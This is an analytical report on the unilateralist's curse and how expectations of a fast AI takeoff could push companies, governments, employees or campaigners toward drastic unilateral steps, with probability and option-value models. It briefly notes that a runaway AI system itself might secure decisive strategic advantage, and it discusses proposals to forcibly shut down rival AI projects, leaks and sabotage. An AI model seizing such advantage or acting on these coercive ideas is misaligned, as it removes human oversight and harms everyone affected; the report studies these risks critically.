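# The unilateralist's curse and drastic action by actors who expect an imminent AI takeoff

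## What the unilateralist's curse is and where belief in a sudden AI takeoff enters

The unilateralist's curse is a problem that arises when any one of many well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment about whether the step is wise. Whoever rates the step most highly takes it, so such groups take harmful steps too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), where they introduced it with a hypothetical example. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery would let other researchers start on defences, but somebody could also use it to build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon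 become widely known.

Nobody in this story is selfish, and the scientist who spoke may have thought about it as hard as the rest. His opinion settled the matter because any one of them could end the secret by speaking. Suppose that publication really would do more harm than good, and that each scientist may misjudge this in either direction. Those who overestimate the harm have no effect on the outcome, since they would have stayed quiet anyway. But a scientist who is too hopeful by a large enough margin will release the information. The more scientists there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them makes an error that large.

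In a similar real case, a team under the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta, funded by the pharmaceutical company Tonix, bought gene fragments by mail order in 2016 and assembled them into horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. The team hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics feared it would help someone make smallpox. Two leading journals rejected the paper and a third published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was an instance of the curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred pursues research best left alone. The journals were in much the same position as the scientists, since a paper needs only one editor to accept it. But the case is an instance of the curse only if the work did more harm than good, and people still disagree about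 that.

### The conditions for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can take or block an action, whatever the others think. The curse can arise only if any one of several actors can take the action alone, and each aims at the common good but may misjudge it.

The assumption of good will separates the curse from the harm caused by selfishness. A factory owner who poisons a river for profit also harms others without their consent, but better motives would prevent that harm and would not prevent the curse. The curse doesn't require anyone to be biased either. In the mathematical model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it, and the group still acts too often. The assumption of good will only partly fits real AI companies, which have investors and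 rivals, and ordinary self-interest is enough to explain some of what they do.

A similar problem, the veto problem, arises when a group can act only if every member agrees. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group misses out on actions that would have done good.

The 2016 paper also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. That is reasonable for a leaked recipe, but much less so for building the first very powerful AI, because those who want to build it first usually think the outcome depends on who does. To them a competitor's doubts are weak evidence, since the competitor is judging a different act. This argument doesn't remove the problem, because several companies can each believe that they are the safest developer, and the one that most overrates itself has the strongest reason to go ahead.

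### Takeoff and the last moment to act

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, but they disagree about most other parts of the definition. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* surveys the usage and lists more than ten versions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between a system at about human level and one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In his account, a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test each stronger system before building the next.

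Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even this slow takeoff would be extremely disruptive by ordinary standards. Other definitions depend on how many projects advance together. In the "hard" takeoff that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes, a single system quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that output could come to double in months, but doubts that one project would leave all the others behind.

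In this report, a fast takeoff means that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months, too quickly for institutions to respond. This definition is somewhat looser than Bostrom's because the exact number of days matters less for the curse than whether anyone has time to respond.

Someone who expects a sudden takeoff has a particular reason to believe there is a last moment to act. Today several companies have systems of comparable strength, legislatures can still pass laws, and people can correct many mistakes after the fact. But if one system pulls away from the rest within weeks, whoever controls it, or the system itself, may be able to settle matters permanently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this position, called decisive strategic advantage, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.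 A rival, a regulator or a worried employee who wants to do something about it would have to act beforehand. They may also fail to see the moment coming, because on some accounts takeoff happens without warning, and anyone who waited for clear proof would get it too late to use it.

By 2026 such expectations had spread well beyond theorists. In *Import AI 467*, Clark reprinted *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from some 1,300 employees of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. They also write that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict, so the statement is better evidence that many insiders take a fast takeoff seriously than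 that they expect one. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin found that a series of incidents and researchers' warnings had moved self-improving AI to the centre of public debate, but added that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

### Drastic steps and the people who could take them

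A drastic step is an action that has large, hard-to-reverse effects on others and is taken without their agreement. The most familiar one in AI is racing to develop advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended this to the United States in June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of the lead to make AI safe.

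Others with the same fear want a company to halt alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops training stronger models and resumes if the others do not follow. This is at most a borderline case of drastic action, because the company can undo it. A permanent halt that gives the lead to a less careful rival would clearly be drastic.

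*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) compares two plans that show how far apart the same belief can lead people. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", calls on people who think their AI company is reckless to leave at once and explain their concerns to the press and to governments. Under the rival plan, safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep the rival plan available, although *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments.

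Disclosing secrets is an older kind of drastic step. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and printed it. They accepted that this might help other countries get the bomb, but thought that bringing nuclear policy under public scrutiny justified the risk. An AI employee who leaked a training method to break one company's lead would be taking a similar risk.

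The remaining steps target rivals directly, through coercion or sabotage. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch reported that some acquaintances had argued, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously, for helping one well-intentioned team to shut down every other advanced AI project by force, though perhaps without violence. Critch rejects the idea in his essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. A pivotal act is a single large action that is meant to be enough to remove the danger from AI.

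The actors able to take these steps vary greatly by step. Only companies and states can race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the cost of a first superintelligence project would limit the field to well-resourced states that control laboratories, data centres and chip plants. It describes the United States as choosing between its own project and a system of joint control that includes China. Governments can also threaten each other's projects or block supplies. Employees can resign, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, urges people who are building something that might kill everyone to stop and to tell others to stop. Employees can also leak information, which campaigners can publish. A few campaigners might turn to sabotage.

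These differences affect the strength of the curse, because the chance that someone takes a mistaken step grows with the number of actors able to take it. Thousands of employees may be able to leak, while only a handful of organisations could lead a race. The strength of the curse also depends on what one actor can bring about alone. A single leak ends a secret, but a company that halts its own work does not stop AI development, although it may change who is in front.

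### Why AI is exposed to the curse, and what a fast takeoff adds

The curse does little damage in most of life. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument of Bostrom and colleagues and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should nearly always pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs back ideas that most people think worthless, and society gains from their trying even though most of them fail. A single city could conceivably cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that any city would do so over the world's objections. International negotiations are long, and governments share their information and estimates during them.

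Armstrong names three kinds of case that lack such protection. With tail risks, meaning small chances of enormous harm, there is little past data, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different views, which makes an extreme estimate more likely. In under-regulated areas, nobody catches the mistake. His example is leaded petrol, introduced in the 1920s, when governments had no effective means of controlling pollution. New technologies seldom have rules in place before they arrive, and a large technology company can release one to a great many people at once. Future AI, "not current", as Armstrong wrote in 2016, falls into all three categories. He concluded only that developers should not rely on their first, naive judgment, not that they should never go ahead. Ten years later, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to set the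 pace of AI development deliberately, which suggests that the gap he identified remains.

Expecting a fast takeoff could make the problem worse in three ways. First, it leaves less time to consult. Bostrom and colleagues observe that communication between actors is often slow and difficult even in calm conditions, and the negotiations that Armstrong relies on take years. Second, it raises the stakes, because acting wrongly and failing to act may both be impossible to undo. Higher stakes make each mistake more harmful, and they also make mistakes more frequent if they spread people's estimates further apart. Third, it reduces the value of waiting. A person who is unsure can normally put off an irreversible decision and learn more, but as Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, fear of coming second in a winner-takes-all race makes delay less attractive.

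Actors also differ in how strongly they expect an imminent takeoff. Among people who rate a drastic step about the same, those most convinced that time is short will tend to move first, so an error about timing can trigger the step, just as an error about its value can. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, an example in the 2016 paper, realised in 1939 that uranium could yield an explosion of unprecedented power and resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak. An actor who fears a fast takeoff may also be right about the timing.

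Views on this problem fall into roughly four camps. The first would hold back, following Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, under which an actor should act alone, or block alone, only as often as would remove the group's bias. The second would act early, arguing that an actor who waits for agreement while the chance to act is running out has in effect decided against acting. The third distrusts deference, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* supports this position by citing Bostrom and colleagues' 2016 concession that history does not clearly favour their principle. The fourth would decide together. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes many acts by many institutions instead of a single pivotal one, while the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

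## The case for holding back: the most optimistic of many judges decides

The argument for holding back starts from a simple probability model of the curse that is not specific to AI. Bostrom and colleagues built the model in their 2016 paper to calculate how often a group of well-meaning people will take a harmful step, and how much more cautious each of them would have to be to prevent it.

### The model

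Suppose that N people can each take a certain step, whose true value for the common good is V*. V* is positive if the step would make the world better and negative if it would make the world worse. Nobody knows V*, but each person has an estimate of it, which is V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, so one person's error gives no clue to anyone else's. Bostrom and colleagues begin with "naive" actors, who take the step whenever their own estimate is above zero. A naive actor may have thought very hard about the estimate, but then takes it at face value.

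Let F(x) be the chance that a person's error is no larger than x. When the step is harmful, a person mistakes it for a good one only if their error is larger than −V*, since anything smaller leaves the estimate below zero. Each person therefore holds back with probability F(−V*). Independent probabilities multiply, so all N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

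1 − F(−V*)^N.

In the paper's main example, the step has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. One person deciding alone wrongly takes the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 29% with two people and 58% with five. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four people, but the exact figure there is 49.9%. In another of their hypothetical cases, any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it. If the true value were −1, the model would give a 97% chance of at least one nation going ahead, even though each would judge correctly 84% of the time.

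The chance also depends on how harmful the step is relative to the spread of the estimates. With five people, a mildly harmful step, with a value of −0.5, goes ahead 84% of the time, but one with a value of −2 goes ahead only 11% of the time, because someone must make a larger error to favour it. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 2, the step worth −2 goes ahead 58% of the time, just as the step worth −1 did before. Even a very harmful step can become likely if enough people are able to take it. Any one person would misjudge a step worth −3 about once in 740 cases, but if a thousand people could take it, the chance that at least one would is 74%. A company with a thousand employees who could each leak a dangerous method would be in that position if their errors were independent.

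If a step is good, with a true value of +1, a group of naive actors misses it only if every member is too pessimistic. That happens about 0.01% of the time in a group of five, whereas one person acting alone would miss it 16% of the time. Any rule that makes the group's members more cautious will give up some of this advantage.

The result doesn't depend on the bell curve. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that the chance of a mistake approaches certainty as the group grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong a person can be and the step is bad enough to lie beyond it. If everyone tends to underestimate the value of acting, the curse may usefully offset that bias in smaller groups, but in a large enough group somebody will still be too hopeful. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the problem remains, in a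 milder form, when people can undo the step, because undoing it uses up resources and people who disagree may keep reversing one another's work.

### The winner's curse

Economists had already met the same problem in auctions. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, trace the story to 1971, when three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns "year after year" on offshore drilling leases. A tract of seabed holds the same oil whoever drills it, but each company has to bid on its own geologists' estimate. Those estimates may be right on average, but the winner is usually the company with the highest estimate, which is probably too high. Thaler (1988) quotes the engineers as saying that a company that has beaten fifty rivals should feel "ill."

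The winner's curse arises only when the thing for sale is worth about the same to everyone and nobody is sure how much. EconPort's *Winner's Curse* contrasts an investor with a person who buys a house only to enjoy owning it and knows exactly what that is worth to them. The person buying for enjoyment can't overpay as long as the price is below that figure, and other people's lower bids are no reason to doubt it. For the investor, every lower bid is a sign that the price may be too high. Bostrom and colleagues model actions that affect everyone on the investor's case, with the common good in place of the winning bidder's profit.

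Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested the effect on 419 business students in Boston. In each auction, the students bid for the value of a collection of coins or paper clips, which was always worth $8.00, unknown to them. Each student also wrote down a best estimate of the value and was told the size of the bidding group, which ranged from 4 to 26. The estimates averaged only $5.13, far below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner would have lost about two dollars. A few very high bids account for part of that average, since the expected winning bid was below $8.00 in 22 of the 48 auctions.

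The students also failed to adjust for the number of rivals. Beating 25 rivals is stronger evidence of having overestimated than beating three, so bidders should bid less when they have more rivals. In the experiment, each additional bidder lowered the average bid by less than one cent, which Bazerman and Samuelson could not distinguish from no effect. Kagel and Levin report that even people who had learned to avoid the curse against a few rivals suffered from it again when the auction grew from four bidders to seven, and that experienced executives did no better than students in the laboratory. They add that evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because the data are unreliable and low profits can have other causes.

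The comparison is worrying because bidders in auctions can learn from their mistakes much more easily than people considering drastic steps. A company that overpays for a lease loses its own money and can bid lower next year. When someone wrongly takes a step that affects the whole world, most of the harm falls on other people, and there may be no second chance.

### Why a larger group can judge better and act worse

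Adding competent people makes the outcome worse here, but it makes a majority vote more reliable under the conditions of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

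In the model with a true value of −1, a majority of five people would wrongly approve the step only 3% of the time, but at least one of the same five would wrongly approve it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues explain that as the number of independent estimates grows, their average tends to settle near the true value, while the highest one moves further above it. With bell-curve errors of standard deviation 1, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 too high, and the highest of a hundred is about 2.5 too high. The average of a hundred estimates is typically off by about 0.1.

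So the group as a whole has good information about the step but uses it poorly, because the outcome depends on a single extreme opinion. This is the main reason to think the curse has a remedy. The group could decide better if it found a way to count the other opinions, even if nobody became wiser or better informed.

Real groups won't do as well as Condorcet's theorem predicts. The encyclopedia's entry calls the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible "untenable", because even voters who never speak to each other share evidence and habits of thought, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

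### How much more cautious an actor should be

An actor can partly correct for the curse without talking to anyone. If somebody else is going to take the step, it will happen whatever the actor decides. The actor's decision matters only if everyone else has declined, so the actor should estimate what the step would be worth if they had. In that case, several other people, each about as well placed to judge, have considered the same question and decided against acting, which is evidence that should lower the actor's estimate.

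EconPort also advises bidders to assume that their estimate is the highest and discount it accordingly, because they are likely to win only if it is. Economists call this bid shading. In Michigan Public's *How to avoid 'The Winner's Curse'* (2025), Thaler suggests that bidders ask themselves whether they would be happy to win, and says they should bid more cautiously the more competitors they have.

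To turn this into a number, Bostrom and colleagues need a starting belief about what such steps are usually worth. They assume that true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that a step is as likely to be good as bad before anyone has examined it. The errors in people's estimates have the same spread. Everyone then follows the same rule and goes ahead only if their estimate is above some threshold T. The average benefit to the group is

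∫ V P(V) [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV,

where P(V) is the starting probability of a true value V, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N estimates exceeds the threshold. The best threshold is the value of T that makes this average as large as possible.

The threshold for acting is zero for a single actor, who has nobody else to take into account, 0.54 for two actors, and 1 for four. An actor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold, and who assumes that all the others' estimates fell below it, expects the step to do neither good nor harm. For example, suppose someone in a group of four has an estimate of 1. Even before considering the others, they should expect a true value of about 0.5, because an unusually high estimate is partly luck and estimates vary around the true value as much as true values themselves vary. Once they also suppose that the other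 three have declined, the expected value falls to zero.

The thresholds are close to the amount by which the highest estimate in a group is typically too high, which is 0.56 for two people and 1.03 for four. The correction in the model therefore roughly amounts to subtracting, before acting, the error that the most hopeful member of a group that size would typically make. That member has reason for doubt if their estimate is no higher than luck alone would be expected to produce. Being the most hopeful is not in itself a reason for doubt, since someone always has to be.

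An actor with strong enough evidence should therefore still go ahead. On this account, holding back means requiring a larger margin before acting, and the size of that margin depends on how many others could have acted. The calculation assumes that everyone decides once and at the same time, so it can't show whether someone who thinks time is running out should accept a smaller margin.

In real decisions, actors rarely have the figures that the formula needs: roughly how many others could take the step, how reliable their judgment is, and how those others allow for the curse. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues admit that real actors will start from different beliefs, share some of their information and be unsure how many others there are, and that including all this would make the model far more complicated. They also doubt that people can do such calculations well, or that the value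 of a real decision can be expressed as a single number. How far people correct themselves without a formula is a separate question. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that fully rational actors would avoid the curse's mistakes, but in *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that people usually act alone too often.

### The principle of conformity

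Bostrom and colleagues draw from this model the principle of conformity, under which people should act or block alone only as often as would remove the group's bias. The principle doesn't specify how to achieve this, but they describe three ways.

If people pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides, they may come to agree, and if they don't, they will at least have better estimates. But this takes time, the people concerned may not know who the others are, and even thoroughly informed people often still disagree. Pooling may also be impossible when the disputed step is itself a disclosure, because scientists who are unsure whether to publish a dangerous recipe cannot consult everyone who might have it without spreading it further.

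Alternatively, each person can adjust their own estimate, as in the calculation above. This is deference in belief, since the actor comes to think less well of the step. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann shows that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot continue to disagree. Bostrom and colleagues don't rely on this much, because real people start from different beliefs and seldom know exactly what others have concluded.

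The remaining way is to defer in action, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor may remain convinced that the step is right and still leave the decision to the group, or to one person in it. This is less demanding intellectually but takes more self-restraint. For instance, a company that believed a pause would be disastrous would have to observe one that the others had voted for. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with quite different moral theories could accept such a norm, either because things go better when everybody follows it or because it helps each person do what they already have reason to do.

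One proposed norm for avoiding the unilateralist's curse is to follow existing laws and customs wherever these would prevent the curse if everyone followed them. For example, after two studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. An editor who respects that agreement gives up the power to publish on their own judgment. The advantage of this norm is that people already accept many of the rules. But it fails where no rule exists, and national laws can move the problem from individuals to countries, because the country most optimistic about an action is the most likely to permit it. This matters for AI because several countries are developing it under different laws.

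If no rule covers the step, the actors able to take it can hold a majority vote and abide by the result. If a vote is impossible, each can try to predict how it would go and act only if they expect a majority in favour. This norm needs no communication, but people tend to assume that others think as they do, so the most optimistic actor would be too confident of winning the imagined vote. The norm should still help somewhat if such actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

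Bostrom and colleagues also consider a deliberately silly rule, under which only the tallest person able to take the step may decide. Height has nothing to do with good judgment, but even an arbitrary choice of decision-maker removes the group's tendency to act too often, because the decision no longer automatically falls to the most optimistic member. They don't recommend the rule, since the tallest person may be biased and hardly anyone would accept it.

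The paper compares these approaches by calculating the average result at different true values for a group of five and for an all-knowing decision-maker. Under the same assumptions, the chances of error at true values of −1 and +1 are as follows.

| How the five decide | Chance of taking the harmful step (−1) | Chance of missing the good step (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
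| An arbitrary member decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each uses the corrected threshold (about 1.13) | 8% | 5% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All share their information and act on the average | 1% | 1% |

Most of the improvement comes from stopping the most optimistic person from deciding alone. Picking one person arbitrarily to decide cuts the chance of the harmful mistake from 58% to 16%, although it ignores what the other four people know. The corrected threshold halves the remaining risk and needs no communication, but it depends on everybody using it and on all the figures behind it being right. Voting does even better, and Bostrom and colleagues note that it comes close to matching the all-knowing decision-maker. Perfectly predicting the majority's view would work as well as holding a vote. Bostrom and colleagues give no score for following existing institutions, whose quality varies.

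Actors using any method in the table that reduces harmful mistakes also miss more good opportunities than naive actors do. The increase is negligible with voting or shared information. It is larger when the actors cannot communicate, and it rises sharply for steps that are only moderately good. At a true value of +0.5, five actors using the threshold would miss the opportunity about 22% of the time.

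### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues question whether a vote on a drastic step should be limited to the people able to take it. Suppose two of three such people favour the step, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. It seems wrong for two people to outvote millions, so perhaps everyone affected should have a vote, or everyone competent to judge.

Counting only the votes of people able to act may also bias the result, since some people never acquired the means because they had already decided the step was a bad idea. This objection is particularly strong in AI. The organisations that could build the most advanced systems were founded and funded by people who thought building them was worthwhile, while researchers who decided otherwise mostly work elsewhere. A vote among the leading companies would leave out many of the people most likely to vote no, so even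 an honest majority could reproduce the optimism that voting is meant to correct.

There are also reasons to limit who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each alter the climate. Four agree to be bound by a vote, and the fifth wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote would give it influence over the others without giving up its own freedom to act, and excluding it might encourage countries to commit. Outsiders may also lack essential information. The public can't judge whether scientists should release a dangerous discovery without learning what it is, although the 2013 version suggests that the scientists could imagine how an informed public would vote. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote, and say only that the people able to act are at least fairly easy to identify.

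### What the model takes for granted

The figures above assume that the actors want the same thing, that their errors are independent, and that the step has the same value whoever takes it. Real cases can easily depart from all three assumptions, as the introduction of rabbits to Australia did, one of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples. In their account, many people could have released rabbits there, and Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859. He remarked that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became one of the country's worst pests.

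Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, largely confirmed Austin's responsibility. They compared the genes of rabbits from across the continent with those of British, French and domestic rabbits. Of 62 rabbits from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single group, which they traced to the area of England where Austin was born. His 24 animals multiplied so fast that by 1865 he reported killing 20,000 on his estate, and rabbits now cost Australian farming an estimated $200 million a year. But Austin was not the first to import rabbits. Five domestic rabbits arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, and over the next seventy years settlers kept and moved rabbits all over the country. Nearly all of those populations died out or stayed where they were. Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits spread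 because some had wild ancestry, which made them better suited to the bush.

Austin wanted something to hunt, so he wasn't acting purely for the common good. Other people's judgments would not have been independent of his, because everyone had seen the same seventy years of mostly harmless rabbits. A vote of landowners in 1859 might well have gone in his favour. The value of releasing rabbits also depended on who did it, since similar releases by people with tame rabbits did little damage. The example therefore illustrates only the effect of many people being able to act. As long as anybody could import rabbits, somebody was likely to import the wrong ones eventually.

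Actors with selfish motives will take harmful steps even more often than the model predicts, and advice about correcting their estimates won't stop them. When actors tend to make the same errors, enlarging the group adds less danger than the formula implies, because the group is less likely to include someone with an extreme opinion, but voting and sharing information also protect the group less. Armstrong gives the example of scientists doing research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous, who tended to respond to critics by relying on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own. Agreement among such people is weak evidence that a step is safe.

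The assumption of equal value causes the most trouble in a race to build advanced AI, where a developer may hurry because it trusts its own safety measures more than its rivals'. Tan calls this "benevolent preemption". The reasoning behind the corrected threshold doesn't carry over directly, because it requires an actor to suppose that everyone else has declined. A developer in a race expects the others to go ahead, and thinks its own decision matters for that reason.

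The developer should still apply a version of the correction to its opinion of itself, which may be inflated in the way a winning auction bid can be. Before relying on its supposed advantage in safety, it should ask how large a competent outsider would judge that advantage to be, and how many of its rivals believe the same of themselves.

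## The case for acting early: waiting loses its value when the chance is closing

Bostrom and colleagues treat doing nothing as the cautious choice. People who favour acting early think this stops being true when a fast takeoff is near, because if one system pulls ahead while an actor is still gathering evidence, that actor has also made an irreversible choice, without meaning to. They accept that acting early may mean acting on a false alarm.

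The strength of this argument depends on the value of waiting, which economists have studied since the 1970s, mostly in cases about land and factories.

### What waiting is worth

The option value of waiting is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. The economist Claude Henry worked out the basic idea in 1974, as did Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a planner who must decide whether to develop a tract of wild land now or leave it for a second period, when the planner will know how much each use is worth. Developing now settles the second period as well, because nobody can restore the wilderness, while leaving the land alone keeps both uses open. Choosing after learning the facts does at least as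 well, on average, as picking the use with the better average beforehand. The difference is the option value, which a planner who simply compares the average benefits today will miss.

Dixit and Pindyck later made the same idea central to the theory of business investment, and Fisher proved that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a numerical example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected $386 in today's money, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. By waiting, the firm gives up a year's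 sales but avoids building a factory that would lose money.

Pindyck notes that if the firm had to build today or never, it should build today, since $300 is better than nothing. In many real cases, the firm can wait but may lose its chance. Suppose a competitor may take over the market during the year unless the firm has already built. Waiting is then worth $386 multiplied by the chance that the market is still free, so it is worth less than the $300 from building today if the competitor's chance of arriving exceeds about 22%. Pindyck's own examples of firms that can't wait long include one that expects a rival in a market with room for only one firm, and one whose patent or mineral lease is about to expire.

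McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found the same effect in a more general model, in which the value of a project drifts unpredictably. With no deadline, it can be right to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. They then add a chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless, as when a competitor releases a better version of a product that a firm has been holding back. Raising this chance has the same effect as raising the interest rate. It makes the opportunity less valuable and lowers the benefit the firm should require before investing.

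Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime. The OECD likewise treats the chance to gather new information as essential.

Option value sometimes favours acting early. A government that limits pollution can relax the limits later, but it may be unable to revive a lake that it has allowed to die, so acting at once keeps more options open. People who want to act early on AI think a takeoff would be similarly hard to reverse. But many of the steps they consider are also hard to reverse, so either acting or waiting may close off options.

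### A model of a closing chance

We can compare the two mistakes with a two-period model. Suppose an actor is considering a drastic step against a danger that is real with probability q. Acting gains G if the danger is real and loses H if it isn't. An actor who waits one period learns whether the danger is real, but the chance to act disappears during that period with probability h, the closing rate.

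Acting now has an expected value of

qG − (1 − q)H.

An actor who waits will act only if the danger proves real and the chance is still there, so waiting is worth

q(1 − h)G.

Acting now is better only if the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

q/(1 − q) > H/(hG).

The left-hand side is the odds that the danger is real. Waiting avoids the harm of acting on a false alarm, but it loses the gain from acting if the danger is real and the chance to act disappears. The table shows how likely the danger must be for acting now to be better than waiting.

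| Closing rate (h) | Equal stakes (G = H) | Gain ten times the loss (G = 10H) | Loss ten times the gain (H = 10G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 91% |

If ignoring a real danger and acting on a false alarm would be equally bad, an actor with plenty of time should be nearly certain of the danger before acting, but at the last moment a 50% chance is enough. If ignoring a real danger would be ten times as bad, a 9% chance can justify acting at the last moment. In the right-hand column, urgency makes little difference. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for some drastic steps than for others. An employee who resigns and explains why does limited harm if the fear is wrong, whereas a government that attacks a rival's data centres over a false alarm may start a war.

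The bottom row is also a lower limit. When h is 1, waiting is the same as never acting, so the actor should go ahead only if the step is better than doing nothing. A closing chance only removes a reason to wait. With equal stakes, someone who thinks the danger is 40% likely should not act, however fast the chance is closing.

The right value of h depends on how long it takes to learn whether the danger is real. If the chance to act has a 10% risk of disappearing each month, the risk over a year is 72%. With equal stakes, an actor who would need a year to find out should act now if the danger is more than 58% likely. However, an actor loses little by waiting if several others would be able and willing to take the same step later.

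So far the model assumes that waiting always reveals the truth. Suppose it does so only with probability r, and otherwise leaves the actor as unsure as before, with one last opportunity to act if the chance hasn't closed. The condition for acting now becomes

q/(1 − q) > (H/G) × [h + r(1 − h)]/h.

With equal stakes and a closing rate of 0.1, the probability of danger needed to justify acting now falls from 91% to 66% if waiting has only a 10% probability of settling the question. If waiting would produce no new evidence, it falls to 50%, the same as for a choice between now and never. An actor can therefore have good reason to move early, even when the chance to act is closing slowly, if further evidence is unlikely.

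In practice, the actor has to guess all these quantities. Suppose the true probability of danger is 50%, the true closing rate is 20%, and G is really three times H. The odds of danger are then 1, but the basic condition requires odds above 1.67, so everybody should wait. An actor whose estimate of either the closing rate or G is twice the true value will go ahead, and so will one who overestimates both by 30%.

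The rule multiplies these estimates together, so their errors compound and the unilateralist's curse gets worse. Suppose five actors face the situation just described, and their estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (with the logarithms of the estimates following a bell curve). If they misjudge only the closing rate, each has about a 10% chance of wrongly acting, and the chance that at least one of them does is 42%. If they also misjudge the odds of danger and the size of G, independently and to the same degree, these chances rise to 23% and 74%.

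An error about timing alone can lead an actor to take the step, so an actor who wants to correct for the curse should ask why the others have not acted. If they share the fear but think there is still time, their inaction is evidence about h but little evidence about q.
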